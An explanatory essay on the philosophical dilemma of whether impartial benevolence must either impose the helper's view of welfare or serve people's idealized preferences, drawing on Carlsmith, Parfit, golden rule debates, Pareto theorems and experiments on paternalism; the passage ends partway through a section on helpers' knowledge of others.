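# Impartial benevolence between imposing one's will and satisfying idealized preferences

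## What is the dilemma?

Impartial benevolence is concern for the welfare of others that gives equal weight to equal welfare, whoever has it. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Utilitarians hold that morality requires only that we maximize total welfare, but non-utilitarians can also be guided by impartial benevolence when they give to charity. Both groups need a view of what welfare is, because people who agree that they should help someone can still disagree about what would help.

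Suppose a benefactor can either buy Joe a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day builds a utopia, which Joe will never see. The cruise would do Joe good, but he has thought it over, wants the utopia far more, and has asked her for it. Which should she choose if she is acting for his sake?

The case and the dilemma behind it come from Joe Carlsmith's *In search of benevolence* (2021), in which Carlsmith himself is the recipient. On the first horn, welfare is something other than the satisfaction of what people would want overall, on reflection. A benefactor who promotes welfare will then sometimes give people one thing when they would rather have had another. She imposes her will on them, though often mildly, since they may still prefer her gift to nothing. On the second horn, welfare is exactly the satisfaction of what people would want overall, on reflection.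 The benefactor then avoids imposing her will, but she may have to serve preferences that seem quite arbitrary. She may also have to let one being suffer because enough others prefer it, even if those others will never find out.

### Equal concern

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry defines conduct as altruistic when it is motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Brad Hooker's *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* describes impartial benevolence as "an equal concern for the good of each", meaning that a benefit to one person has the same moral importance as a benefit of the same size to anyone else. For example, if Bob's welfare is 10 and Sally's is 20, an impartial altruist would not care whether the two swapped welfare levels.

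Giving people equal weight can still lead to very unequal treatment. William Godwin argued in 1793 that a rescuer at a burning building should save Archbishop Fénelon before a chambermaid, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's own mother, because Fénelon's writing would benefit thousands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) entry uses the case to distinguish treating people equally from treating them as equals, and reports a doubt about whether Godwin's chambermaid is even treated as an equal.

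Hardly anyone wants to live by impartial benevolence alone. Hooker observes that someone who did would give up both kidneys and her heart if three strangers needed them. He thinks friends and family have a claim to some favour. But he also thinks that a person who runs the UN's world food programme must give everyone's welfare equal weight, as long as she avoids murder, fraud and the other things morality forbids. The dilemma arises for anyone who tries to be impartially benevolent in even one part of her life.

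### Theories of welfare

What is good for a person differs from what is good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a donation to a development charity. The donation may be morally good and may benefit other people, but whether making it was good for the donor is an open question. Similarly, Joe's wish for a utopia is admirable, but its fulfilment may not benefit him.

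Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into three families. Hedonism is the view that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to preference theories, which Parfit called desire-fulfilment theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Most of the literature has adopted this division. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls it "now-standard" but argues against it and proposes a broader classification.

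In one of Parfit's examples, a woman strongly wants other people not to deceive her, but they do, and she never finds out. A hedonist thinks she loses nothing, since her experience is the same as if they had been honest. A preference theorist holds that the deception is bad for her because she did not want it. An objective-list theorist reverses the explanation, holding that people do not want to be deceived because deception is bad for them.

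Preference theorists disagree about which desires matter. Chris Heathwood's *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) calls a theory unrestricted if it treats all of a person's desires, actual or idealized, as relevant to her well-being, and restricted if it leaves some out. Parfit's Success Theory, for instance, counts only desires about one's own life. He rejected the unrestricted version because it implies that if he hopes a stranger will recover, and the stranger does, his own life goes better even if he never hears about it.

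Some wants rest on a mistake. A woman who asks for the glass on the table because she thinks it holds water does not want the petrol that is in it. The dilemma therefore concerns idealized preferences, meaning what a person would want if they were fully informed and had reflected carefully. Parfit quotes an early version from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who considered the idea that a man's good is what he would now seek if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick noted that the ideal element in this definition is "entirely interpretable in terms of fact" and involves no judgement of value, so one can say what Joe would want on reflection without first settling what is good for him.

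### Two tables

Carlsmith distinguishes two pictures that people tend to conflate. Each can be drawn as a table with a row for each being and a column for each way the whole world might go. In a preference table, the rows are for agents, and the numbers show how much an idealized version of each agent would favour each world. In a welfare table, the rows are for beings whose lives can go well or badly, and the numbers show how good each world is for them. Because the tables look alike, it is easy to slide from "Bob prefers this" to "this is better for Bob".

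The slide is safe only if Bob is entirely selfish. Suppose that he has a sister, and that he wants her not to suffer even if he will never hear of it. With figures invented for the purpose, the two tables might look like this:

| | Sister suffers, Bob never hears of it | Sister does not suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's preference score | 2 | 8 |
| Bob's welfare | 6 | 6 |
| Sister's preference score | 1 | 8 |
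| Sister's welfare | 1 | 8 |

The sister's two rows match, so her case alone would not reveal that there are two tables. Bob's rows differ because her suffering is bad from his point of view, since he wants it to stop, but does not make his life go worse, since he neither feels it nor knows about it. Bob is not unusual. Parents want their children to prosper after the parents are dead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this cannot be a disguised wish for the parents' own satisfaction, since they will not be alive to feel it.

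The difference matters when someone adds up the scores, assuming such scores can be added at all. On the preference table, relieving the sister gains 6 points for Bob and 7 for her, 13 in total. On the welfare table, it gains only her 7. Suppose the benefactor's only alternative is a favour to a third person that scores 10 on either table. She relieves the sister if she goes by preferences, but does the favour if she goes by welfare.

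The tables also differ in how one would fill them in. What an agent would want on reflection is roughly a question of fact, while what is good for someone is a normative question. Philosophers usually take the welfare table to record what a being should want from the limited standpoint of its own interests, and that "should" needs some basis.

Realism is the view that some facts about value hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. A realist can hope that the right welfare table already exists and that careful thought will reveal it. Subjectivism is the view that what is valuable for an agent to pursue depends on that agent's own idealized attitudes. A subjectivist starts with only the preference table and has to draw up any welfare table according to her own attitudes.

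Carlsmith illustrates this with Clippy, an imagined AI system whose only final preference is that there be more paperclips. Clippy sees agents, such as Joe, who want various things. She can find out what Joe would pay for, fight for or trade. She doesn't need the idea of what is good for Joe, and might struggle to apply it even to herself, since she doesn't make paperclips for her own sake or anyone else's. Carlsmith also assumes that no amount of reflection would lead Clippy and Joe to value the same things. He addresses the dilemma mainly to subjectivists, and thinks it troubles realists less.

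### One division in place of three

Once the welfare table is separated from the preference table, Parfit's families of theories matter less than whether welfare is the satisfaction of a person's idealized preferences overall or anything else. Carlsmith divides the theories this way. If welfare is the satisfaction of those preferences, the two tables are the same, and impartial benevolence becomes preference utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the summed satisfaction of everyone's preferences. If welfare is anything else, the two tables can differ.

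Hedonists, objective-list theorists and restricted preference theorists all give the second answer, though they usually disagree with one another. Grouping the first two is less surprising, since hedonism can be seen as an objective-list theory with a very short list. Restricted preference theorists might object to being included, because they do care what people want. But they count only some preferences, and a person may care most about the ones they exclude.

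Joe prefers the utopia to the cruise. A hedonist would still send him on the cruise, because he will never experience the utopia. So would a theorist who counts only wishes about one's own life, because a utopia that Joe never sees is not part of his life. An objective-list theorist could include the success of a person's moral hopes on her list, and might then side with Joe in this case. But she has fixed the list and its weights without consulting him, and another recipient's considered priorities could always differ from hers.

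### The argument, step by step

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person guided by impartial benevolence does what best promotes the welfare of others, and gives equal weight to equal welfare.
2. Either welfare is the satisfaction of all of a person's idealized preferences, or it is something else.
3. If it is something else, then promoting a person's welfare will in some cases mean doing what she would not, on reflection, most want.
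4. To do that is to impose one's will on her, and this is objectionable.
5. If welfare is the satisfaction of all idealized preferences, then promoting it impartially will in some cases mean serving arbitrary preferences at great cost, or letting one being suffer because enough others prefer it.
6. To do that is objectionable too.
7. Therefore, whatever welfare is, a person guided by impartial benevolence will in some cases do something objectionable.

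The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to deny one of them. Premise 2 looks safe, since it has the form "this or not this". Some philosophers think that different beings need different theories of welfare, such as one for adults and another for children, or one for humans and another for other animals, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls variabilism. Variabilism would not help much, because the same choice would come up again for each kind of being.

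Premise 1 is more open to attack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon denies that there is a general duty of benevolence. He holds that people have duties to benefit others in specific ways, such as relieving their pain, and can carry these out without a theory of welfare. A milder reply keeps benevolence but limits it. For example, a mother may believe that her grown son would benefit from her advice, but hold it back because his affairs are his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her restraint as moral but not altruistic. A benefactor could respect Joe's request in the same spirit. She would then impose nothing on him, but she would have to admit that benevolence alone would have led her to send him on the cruise.

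Someone could deny premise 3 by claiming that welfare and considered wishes always coincide, even if they are different things. Parfit imagines an objective-list theorist who claims that anyone who knew the facts about what is good for him would want it. But Joe can know all these facts, including that the cruise would be better for him, and still want the utopia. For wishes and welfare to coincide, reflection would have to make people put their own interests first, not just teach them what those interests are, and there is little reason to expect that of Joe or Bob.

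Others will deny premise 4 on the grounds that an unwanted present is hardly an imposition, since the recipient may turn it down. A realist can add that the benefactor is following the facts about what is good for Joe, whatever her own will is. On the other horn, a preference utilitarian can deny premise 5 by arguing that the troubling preferences would not survive idealization, or that some of the beings who seem to hold them do not count. Or she can deny premise 6, accept what her theory implies, and say that the discomfort is not evidence against the theory.

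Carlsmith dislikes both options. His best guess is that the first is less bad and that altruists should accept some element of imposing their will, though he adds that the phrase's connotations may not all apply in the end. The utilitarian writer Brian Tomasik, in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), reports strong intuitions on both sides of the dispute between happiness and preferences, but says that he may in the end side more with idealized preferences.

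## Does giving people what is good for them impose your will on them?

Carlsmith supports premise 4, the charge of imposition, with cases rather than deriving it from a principle, so his support for it depends largely on whether the cases are convincing.

### The cases

Carlsmith, speaking as Joe, says he would be furious to get the cruise after asking for the 5% higher chance of a utopia. It seems strange to him that altruism towards someone would leave that person furious, even if the person likes the cruise better than nothing. Joe's wish is well informed and does no harm, so none of the usual excuses for overruling people applies.

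The case is an imperfect test of impartial benevolence, though. A utopia would presumably hold many happy people, so a hedonist who gave everyone's pleasure equal weight would probably choose the 5% anyway, and Joe would get his wish as a side effect. She disappoints him only if she is trying to benefit him in particular. Carlsmith's case of Sally and Bob avoids this problem because the choice affects only the two people who have views about it.

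Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob also mostly wants pleasure for Sally. The benefactor can either (a) give each of them 5 units of pleasure or (b) give Sally 9 units and Bob none. Carlsmith doesn't quantify Bob's devotion, but suppose Bob gives Sally's pleasure a weight of 0.8 and his own 0.2.

| | (a) 5 units each | (b) 9 units for Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's pleasure | 5 | 9 |
| Bob's pleasure | 5 | 0 |
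| Total pleasure | 10 | 9 |
| Sally's preference score | 5 | 9 |
| Bob's preference score | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2 |

A hedonist benefactor picks (a), which scores 10 to (b)'s 9. Sally and Bob both prefer (b), and Carlsmith stipulates that they would still prefer it after reflection. The benefactor is then the only person who prefers the outcome she chose for their sake, which Carlsmith finds suspicious.

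Bob need only care somewhat more about Sally's pleasure than his own to prefer (b). Under (a) he scores 5 however he divides his concern between them, and under (b) he scores 9 times the share he gives Sally, so he prefers (b) once that share exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. If he weighed her pleasure and his own equally, he would agree with the hedonist. The figures also have to include any pleasure Bob takes in Sally's good fortune. The hedonist prefers (a) by one unit, so she would switch if learning of (b) gave Bob more than one extra unit of pleasure.

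Joe and Bob both want something for others, but little Billy just wants an Xbox, and wants it much more than a wildflower guide. Granny, who has the money, wants him to have the guide. Even if she buys only things on Billy's wish list, she isn't following his ranking, so unless some objective fact settles what is good for Billy, she must be choosing by a standard of her own. Carlsmith describes this as a clash of wills over what becomes of Billy's life, although Billy would rather lose the clash than get no present.

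The harshest case is the experience machine, an imagined device that gives whoever is inside it a stream of wonderful experiences. Carlsmith has spoken with people who believe that, side effects aside, they are morally obliged to push him into one and trap him there, however strongly he objects. Some admit they don't want to do it, and blame their reluctance on biased intuitions. Tomasik quotes a similar description, of "dissident emotional primitives being dragged kicking and screaming into the pleasure chambers". He thinks the preference view captures a sense of individual autonomy better than the happiness view does.

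The machine example is frightening, but it is weak evidence about whether gifts impose the giver's will, because it involves force. As Carlsmith points out, anyone can explain why kidnapping people is wrong without a theory of welfare. A hedonist could agree that the machine would be best for him and still think that nobody may force him into it. The cruise, the even split and the wildflower guide involve no force, so they better test whether benevolence itself involves some imposition.

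### The golden rule test

These benefactors all fail a golden rule test, because the people they helped would, on reflection, wish the benefactors had acted differently. A helper passes the strong form of this test only if the recipients would not wish for a different act. She passes the weak form if they prefer her help to no help. The cruise, the even split and the guide pass only the weak form, and pushing someone into the machine fails both.

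Under almost any theory of welfare, the weak form is fairly easy to pass, because most things philosophers count as good for people involve those people's own attitudes. Pleasure plausibly consists partly in liking or wanting a state of mind, and friendship requires caring about the friend. Knowledge is an exception because a person can acquire it without any interest in having it, but then it is less obvious that it benefits him. A benefactor can still fail the weak form by giving someone pleasure. Carlsmith likes pleasure, other things equal, but a large dose right now might distract him from projects that matter more to him.

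The strong form, by contrast, is too demanding without limits. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients will leave somebody wishing she had acted differently, whatever her theory of welfare, and most people who receive a present would have liked a larger one. So the test is fair only if it holds the helper's resources fixed and is applied to a single recipient or to several who agree. Joe's and Billy's cases meet the second condition because each has one recipient, and Sally and Bob's case meets it because they agree.

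Carlsmith credits the idea to Christiano's (2014) post *The golden rule* on the blog Rational Altruist. Christiano writes that the maxim "do unto others as you would have them do unto you" captures most of his moral intuitions. Because the maxim appeals to almost everyone, he sets out to explain why his ethical perspective is still unusual. Part of the explanation is that he applies the maxim to people's preferences about coming into existence.

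However, treating others as you would wish to be treated is different from treating them as they wish. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, illustrates the difference with the Cherry Pie Problem. You love cherry pie, but I loathe it and would rather have chocolate cake. If you plan my party by asking what you would like, I get cherry pie. You could repair the method by imagining that you had my tastes, but Schwitzgebel thinks it is simpler to find out what I prefer. To imagine yourself in my place, you would have to decide which of your desires, beliefs and traits to change. In extreme cases there may be no answer, as when you ask what treat you would want if you were a show poodle.

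Some people call the simpler rule the Platinum Rule: do unto others as they would want done to them. Understanding Humanism, a set of teaching resources, mentions the view that this is just the golden rule applied rationally. I would like to get my favourite flavour of crisps, so I should buy my friend hers. Tomasik applies the same reasoning more broadly. He ultimately wants his own preferences satisfied, and not always more happiness, so he thinks the nicest way to treat others is to satisfy theirs. He calls preference utilitarianism "basically the Golden Rule".

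The argument works only for a helper who wants for herself what Tomasik wants for himself. Suppose Granny is glad that her own grandmother ignored her childhood pleas for sweets and gave her books. She would want others to treat her that way, so the golden rule lets her treat Billy that way. A convinced hedonist who hopes people will make her happy even if she asks for something else can reason the same way about Joe. The golden rule permits what both of them do, though the Platinum Rule forbids it. Despite its name, the strong form of the golden rule test is a version of the Platinum Rule, because it depends on what the recipient wants rather than what the helper wants for herself.

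Defenders of the golden rule have worried that it permits people to impose their own preferences on others. *Golden rule reasoning, moral judgment, and law* reports that they have mainly tried to avoid this by detaching the rule from the desires of both agents and recipients. But a rule that also ignores the recipient's desires can't support Joe's complaint.

The golden rule does not supply the impartiality in impartial benevolence either. Mill thought the rule expressed the whole spirit of utilitarian ethics, but Cofnas argues in *The Golden Rule* that the versions found in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Hinduism and Buddhism do not require anyone to maximize the good of all people impartially, let alone of all sentient beings. He reads Hillel's and Confucius's versions as general encouragement to behave well towards others. If he is right, a helper can use the rule to decide how to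 treat one person, but she needs something else when two people want incompatible things.

The Confucian philosopher Mengzi, writing in the fourth century BCE, starts from the concern people already feel for those close to them and asks them to extend it to strangers. Schwitzgebel puts the reasoning roughly like this: I care about this nearby person and want something for her, this more distant person is like her in the relevant ways, and so I want the same for him. He finds this more attractive than golden rule thinking, which seems to him a little self-centred because it models concern for others on concern for oneself.

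Granny can use this picture in her defence. People who love someone usually have hopes for that person's life, and those hopes don't simply match the person's own preferences. A parent who wants her daughter to have friends and an education would hardly be more loving if she wanted only for her daughter's preferences to be satisfied. If impartial benevolence is this sort of love extended to more people, we should expect what the helper wants for people to differ somewhat from what they want for themselves.

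### When all the recipients agree

When several recipients agree, the strong form of the test amounts to what economists call the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. A hedonist who chooses (a) for Sally and Bob violates this principle, since Sally prefers (b) by 9 to 5 and Bob prefers it by 7.2 to 5. The argument doesn't add Sally's score to Bob's, so it also avoids the worry that the sum would count Sally's pleasure twice.

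Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that conflicts of this kind are very hard to avoid. Their proof covers any method of evaluating outcomes that depends on something besides individuals' utilities, where a person's utility is a number for how strongly she prefers an outcome. They call such methods "non-welfarist", which is confusing because a hedonist counts as a non-welfarist if people care about things other than pleasure, even though she cares only about welfare as she understands it.

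Extending Sally and Bob's case shows how the proof works. Suppose that both also want an old wood to survive, although neither will ever visit it, and that its survival adds 2 points to each one's preference score.

1. If an evaluation depends on something besides utilities, there must be two outcomes that give everyone the same utility but that the evaluator ranks differently. Let the wood fall and give Sally and Bob 5 units of pleasure each, and both score 5. Let the wood stand and give them 3 units each, and both again score 5. They are indifferent, but the hedonist prefers the first outcome, by 10 units of pleasure to 6.
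2. Take the outcome that the evaluator ranks lower and give everyone slightly more of something they all want. With an extra half unit of pleasure each, Sally and Bob score 5.5 when the wood stands, so both now strictly prefer that outcome.
3. If the addition is small enough, it doesn't change the evaluator's ranking. The hedonist still prefers to let the wood fall, by 10 to 7.
4. So the evaluator ranks one outcome above another although everyone strictly prefers the other.

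The proof assumes that the evaluator can place every outcome on a single numerical scale, that everybody wants more of at least one good, and that her evaluation responds to this good continuously, without sudden jumps. A benefactor could avoid the proof's conclusion by giving up continuity. She might consult her theory of welfare only when the recipients are exactly indifferent, and otherwise do what they prefer. She would then let the wood fall in step 1, but change her mind as soon as Sally and Bob had the slightest reason to want it standing. Exact ties are rare, though, so her theory of welfare would hardly ever affect what she gave anyone.

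In Sally and Bob's original case, the hedonist violates the Pareto principle without any such construction, and for a different reason. As long as nothing varies except their pleasure, the total equals five times Bob's preference score minus three times Sally's, which comes to 25 − 15 = 10 for (a) and 36 − 27 = 9 for (b). The hedonist's ranking there depends only on their preference scores, so Kaplow and Shavell's theorem doesn't apply. She violates the principle because her formula gives Sally's score a negative weight. To satisfy it, an evaluator must not only base her ranking on people's preferences but also avoid counting their satisfaction as a drawback.

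Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang accepted the theorem but objected that it covers only a society whose members have one fixed set of preferences. Social choice theorists usually call a method welfarist only if it would apply the same rule to every possible set of preferences. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that this was true but irrelevant to their purpose. Someone who thinks that punishment should fit the crime, for example, already judges a single society by more than its members' utilities. A benefactor choosing for Sally and Bob also faces one fixed set of preferences, so the theorem still applies to her. The objection does leave room for her own values to influence how much weight each person's preferences get, provided that she never chooses against a preference they both share.

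The hedonist has a better answer. She also accepts a Pareto principle, but hers is about welfare, so that an outcome is better if everyone's life goes better in it. Option (a) is consistent with that principle, because Bob's life goes better under (a) and Sally's goes better under (b). She violates only the version about preferences, and whether a benefactor must obey that version is what is in dispute. Kaplow and Shavell prove that she can't keep both her evaluation and the preference version, but their proof doesn't settle which she should give up. She can add that unanimity usually impresses us because we assume that each person is speaking up for himself, whereas in this case nobody speaks up for Bob's own interests, as she thinks somebody should.

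### A definition of altruism built on Pareto

Unlike Kaplow and Shavell, Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) take the helper's own preferences into account in *On pure altruism*. In their model, a parent makes a choice and a descendant lives with it. The parent has no fixed ranking of outcomes. Instead, a rule turns the descendant's preferences into the ranking she acts on. She may also have core preferences, which guide her whenever the descendant is indifferent.

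One parent is more altruistic than another if the descendant always prefers the first parent's choices, whatever the descendant's preferences are. The most altruistic parent is the conformist, who adopts the descendant's ranking. A paternalist's ranking never changes, whatever the descendant prefers. Dziewulski and Woźny define an altruist as a parent who is at least as altruistic as a paternalist with the same core preferences. They prove that altruists are exactly those who obey a Pareto principle between their own core preferences and the descendant's. When the two agree, an altruist follows both.

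Suppose one grandmother gives every child a wildflower guide and another gives every child a chess set. Dziewulski and Woźny show that, if preferences can vary widely enough, neither of these paternalists is more altruistic than the other, because some children would prefer the guide and others the chess set. Granny may sincerely think she has found the better present, but by this measure that doesn't make her more altruistic. The definition of an altruist is also very easy to satisfy, because every paternalist is as altruistic as herself. Even a grandmother who ignores every wish list therefore counts as an altruist, if only as the limiting case.

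The model also can't represent a view of someone's welfare that differs from that person's preferences. Suppose a hedonist would choose (a) regardless of what Sally and Bob wanted, purely because she thinks it does them more good. In the model, her choice can only reflect her own core preferences, which Dziewulski and Woźny describe as her egocentric component, and they use "egocentric" and "paternalistic" for the same kind of parent. Carlsmith has a similar suspicion, that a benefactor who talks about welfare is acting on her own preferences. But the model assumes this, so it isn't independent evidence for his suspicion. Someone who believes that welfare and preferences differ would want a model that can represent both.

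### Is an unwanted gift paternalism?

Overruling people for their own good is usually called paternalism, and whether these benefactors are objectionably paternalistic depends on the definition. Fahmy compares several definitions in *Kantian Perspectives*. John Kleinig holds that a paternalist must restrict somebody's freedom, while Peter de Marneffe holds that the recipient must not want what the paternalist does. On either account, the experience machine is paternalism and the wildflower guide, which Billy would rather have than nothing, is not.

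Seana Shiffrin's definition is broader and doesn't require any interference with liberty. In Fahmy's slightly modified version, an act is paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

- the agent intends it to affect another person, or the sphere in which that person may legitimately decide;
- the agent's sole or main reason is to promote the other person's interests;
- the agent substitutes her own judgment or agency for the other person's, on the grounds that hers is in some respect superior where those interests are concerned.

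Fahmy gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit. A friend who secretly hides or destroys his cigarettes acts paternalistically, even though both of them want him to stop. If she offers to do it and he accepts, she isn't acting paternalistically, because she no longer substitutes her agency for his.

Granny is probably a paternalist by this definition. She wants to benefit Billy, and she trusts her own judgment over his about what will benefit him. Billy is a child, and the objections Fahmy collects mostly concern competent adults, but the case would be much the same if Billy were thirty.

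Joe and Bob are harder to classify. Joe can agree that the cruise would be better for him, and Bob can agree that 5 units of pleasure are better for him than none. If they do, they share the benefactor's judgment about their own interests, and she overrules only the priority they give those interests compared with other things. Michael Cholbi, whom Fahmy quotes, locates the wrong of paternalism in replacing a person's judgment about her own good with someone else's. On that account, neither Joe nor Bob is a victim of paternalism, and it would be more accurate to say that the benefactor refuses to let them be generous.

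The standard objections to paternalism apply unevenly for the same reason. John Stuart Mill's strongest argument against public interference in purely private conduct was that the public would probably misjudge what was good for others. That is a good reason to be modest about choosing presents, but Carlsmith's objection is meant to apply even when the helper judges correctly. Joel Feinberg appealed to a competent adult's sovereign right to decide matters in his own domain, and giving Joe a ticket he can tear up doesn't violate that right. Shiffrin objects that the paternalist disrespects a person's capacity to judge or act, or her control over what is properly hers to decide. This objection covers more than violations of rights, but it still requires that the matter be the recipient's to decide, and it is doubtful that Joe has any such control over the benefactor's money.

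Some defences of paternalism don't help Joe's benefactor either. Sarah Conly thinks that governments may coerce people who choose the wrong means to their own ends, so that they do what they would want if fully informed and rational. Joe has made no mistake about means, and he would want the utopia if fully informed, so Conly's standard gives no reason to correct him.

### Who is wronged by a welcome present?

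A defender of the benefactor can say that giving someone a gift he welcomes does not wrong him. Joe was entitled to nothing. The benefactor gave him something he likes better than nothing, and he was free to turn it down. If she would not have wronged him by keeping her money, it is hard to see how she wrongs him by spending it on him.

This reply is too quick. Suppose a surgeon volunteers to treat an injured woman and can save either her hand or her foot, with the same effort. She is a pianist and begs him to save the hand. He saves the foot because he believes that walking contributes more to a good life. She is better off than if he had stayed at home, and he had no duty to come, but she has a serious complaint against him. So an act can pass the weak form of the golden rule test and still wrong the person it helps.

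The pianist's complaint is so strong partly because she has the authority to decide what happens to her body. Joe would have a similar complaint if he had given the benefactor his own savings to spend on the utopia and she had spent them on a cruise for him instead. His complaint is much weaker when the money is the benefactor's and she could have spent it on herself. Bob's complaint falls somewhere in between, because the 5 units are meant for him but aren't his until she gives them to him.

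It also matters whether the recipient can pass the gift on. If Bob could pass on his 5 units, (a) would be the best choice by everyone's standards. He would give them to Sally, who would then have 10 units instead of 9, Bob's own preference score would rise from 7.2 to 8, and the total would stay at 10. Similarly, Joe could sell a transferable ticket and donate the proceeds. He might still lose something in the exchange, and the benefactor might be disappointed, but he would ultimately decide what her gift achieved. She imposes more on him if she picks a benefit that only he can use, particularly if she picks it for that reason.

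The defender's reply therefore succeeds against premise 4 if the premise means that the benefactor wrongs someone. In ordinary cases she doesn't, because she spends her own money on a present the recipient is glad to have and free to refuse. But Carlsmith's objection doesn't depend on anyone being wronged. He objects that altruism is supposed to be about the other person, and that a benefactor who consults Joe's wish list and then ranks the items herself is only partly guided by Joe. The benefactor can admit this and think it a small fault, or no fault at all, since most people who care about someone also have their own ideas about what would be good for that person.

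## What do people do when they choose for others?

Carlsmith suspects that a benefactor who talks about someone's welfare is acting on her own preferences. Economists have run relevant experiments in which one person decides what another will get or may choose.

Many helpers in these experiments choose something the recipient wouldn't pick. A helper may do so because she thinks he is mistaken and would agree with her if he knew better. She isn't then imposing her will in Carlsmith's sense, even if she has misjudged him, because she is trying to give him what he would want on reflection. But she may also know what he would want on reflection and choose something else, as Joe's benefactor does. Only this second kind of choice is directly relevant to the dilemma, and most experiments can't distinguish it from the first.

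In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) let people donate to a diabetes patient who smoked. The patient was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the market price, so would presumably have preferred the cash. Yet people who could donate patches gave 40% more on average than a separate group who could donate money. When people could donate both, they gave more than 90% of their donations as patches. The results held when the experimenters changed the framing, offered food stamps instead of money, or offered exercise instead of patches.

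These donors clearly cared about more than the patient's current wishes. But what a smoker will pay for patches is a poor guide to what he would want on reflection, since he may badly want to quit even if he won't pay much for them. Some donors may have given patches because they thought he would want them on reflection, and others simply because they wanted him to be healthy.

### Removing the impatient options

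Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, recruited 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne to decide which payments later participants could choose from. Each option combined a sum on the day with a sum six months later, and options that paid more early paid less overall. These helpers could remove any option as long as they left at least one. The table shows one of the menus and the share of 150 helpers who removed each option.

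| On the day | In six months | Total | Helpers who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | €15 | 6.0% |
| €3 | €10 | €13 | 9.3% |
| €5 | €1 | €6 | 32.0% |

Across four such menus, helpers removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient option 5.1% of the time. About 45% of helpers set a minimum level of patience at least once and never restricted choosers in any other way. Another 38% never removed anything.

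Helpers could make their opinion known without removing an option, by writing to the chooser or marking an option as inadvisable. Their own pay didn't depend on what they removed. Removing an option also couldn't spare the chooser the strain of resisting temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the highest-ranked one that was.

Most helpers thought their restrictions did some good. When they had restricted a menu, they called the shorter version better for the chooser 65% of the time and worse 26% of the time. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." To check that helpers weren't just enjoying the control, the experimenters offered options that combined two immediate payments, one in euros and one in an experimental currency whose value only the chooser knew. Because both payments were immediate, the choice no longer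 depended on patience. The share of rounds in which helpers restricted the menu and called this helpful fell from 26.0% to 11.7%.

How often people intervene also depends on whether they decide alone and in private. In *Groups are more Libertarian than Individuals*, Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment, also with 303 helpers, who could limit how impatiently someone chose and how much money that person kept instead of giving to a climate charity. Across both decisions, individuals intervened 51% of the time, but pairs who had to agree intervened 26% of the time. Chat records show that the pairs' first proposals already contained fewer interventions, so persuasion doesn't explain the difference. In a follow-up, individuals also intervened less when they had to announce their decisions to the others in the session. People who decide alone and in private in a laboratory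 may therefore intervene more often than people in a family or on a committee.

### Mistakes or ideals?

Ambuehl and colleagues tested two hypotheses about how helpers decide what is good for a stranger. Under mistakes-projective paternalism, a helper assumes that others make the same mistakes she does, and removes the options she wishes she could resist herself. Under ideals-projective paternalism, she assumes that others share her ideals, or ought to, and tries to bring their choices into line with those ideals.

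The test starts from the equation *c* = *u* − *m*, where *c* is what a person chooses for herself, *u* is the choice she considers ideal, and *m* is the size of her mistake. Higher numbers mean more patience. Someone with an ideal of 10 who makes a mistake of 4 chooses 6. Someone who chooses 9 probably has a higher ideal than someone who chooses 6, makes a smaller mistake, or both. This holds if, as Ambuehl and colleagues assume, people with higher ideals don't also tend to make much larger mistakes.

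If helpers project their own mistakes onto others, impatient helpers should be the strictest, and those who choose patiently for themselves should see little need to restrict anyone. Patient helpers should be the strictest if helpers project their ideals instead. If helpers relied only on accurate information about the population, their strictness would not depend on what they chose for themselves.

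Helpers had made their own choices online three to six days earlier, in questions of a different form, so they were unlikely simply to copy them. Among helpers who restricted anyone, the most patient let choosers take about €1.04 less on the day than the least patient did, out of a largest possible difference of €5. More patient helpers were therefore stricter, as the ideals hypothesis predicts. This result shows only which tendency is stronger on average, and some helpers may still have projected their mistakes.

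The experimenters also made every helper pick a single option for the chooser, which is closer to buying someone a present. The most patient helpers picked options that paid about €1.66 less on the day than the options the least patient helpers picked. This figure includes the helpers who had never removed an option, who had much the same views as everyone else about what was good for the chooser but had declined to enforce them. Someone who has to give a present can leave the choice to the recipient only by giving cash.

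The pattern extends to opinions about real policies. The Cologne participants and 100 others said whether Switzerland should raise its taxes on alcohol and tobacco. Those who binge-drank more often were less likely to support the alcohol tax, and smokers were less likely to support the tobacco tax. If they had wanted to protect the Swiss from weaknesses they shared, they would probably have been more supportive than other people. Drinkers might doubt that such taxes work, so Ambuehl and colleagues ran a separate survey in the United States that took account of beliefs about effectiveness. They found signs of projected ideals for two of the four policies and signs of projected mistakes for none.

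### How well do helpers know the people they help?

Helpers in Cologne tended to expect others to choose as they themselves did, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Among helpers who restricted anyone, the least patient expected an unrestricted chooser to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient expected.

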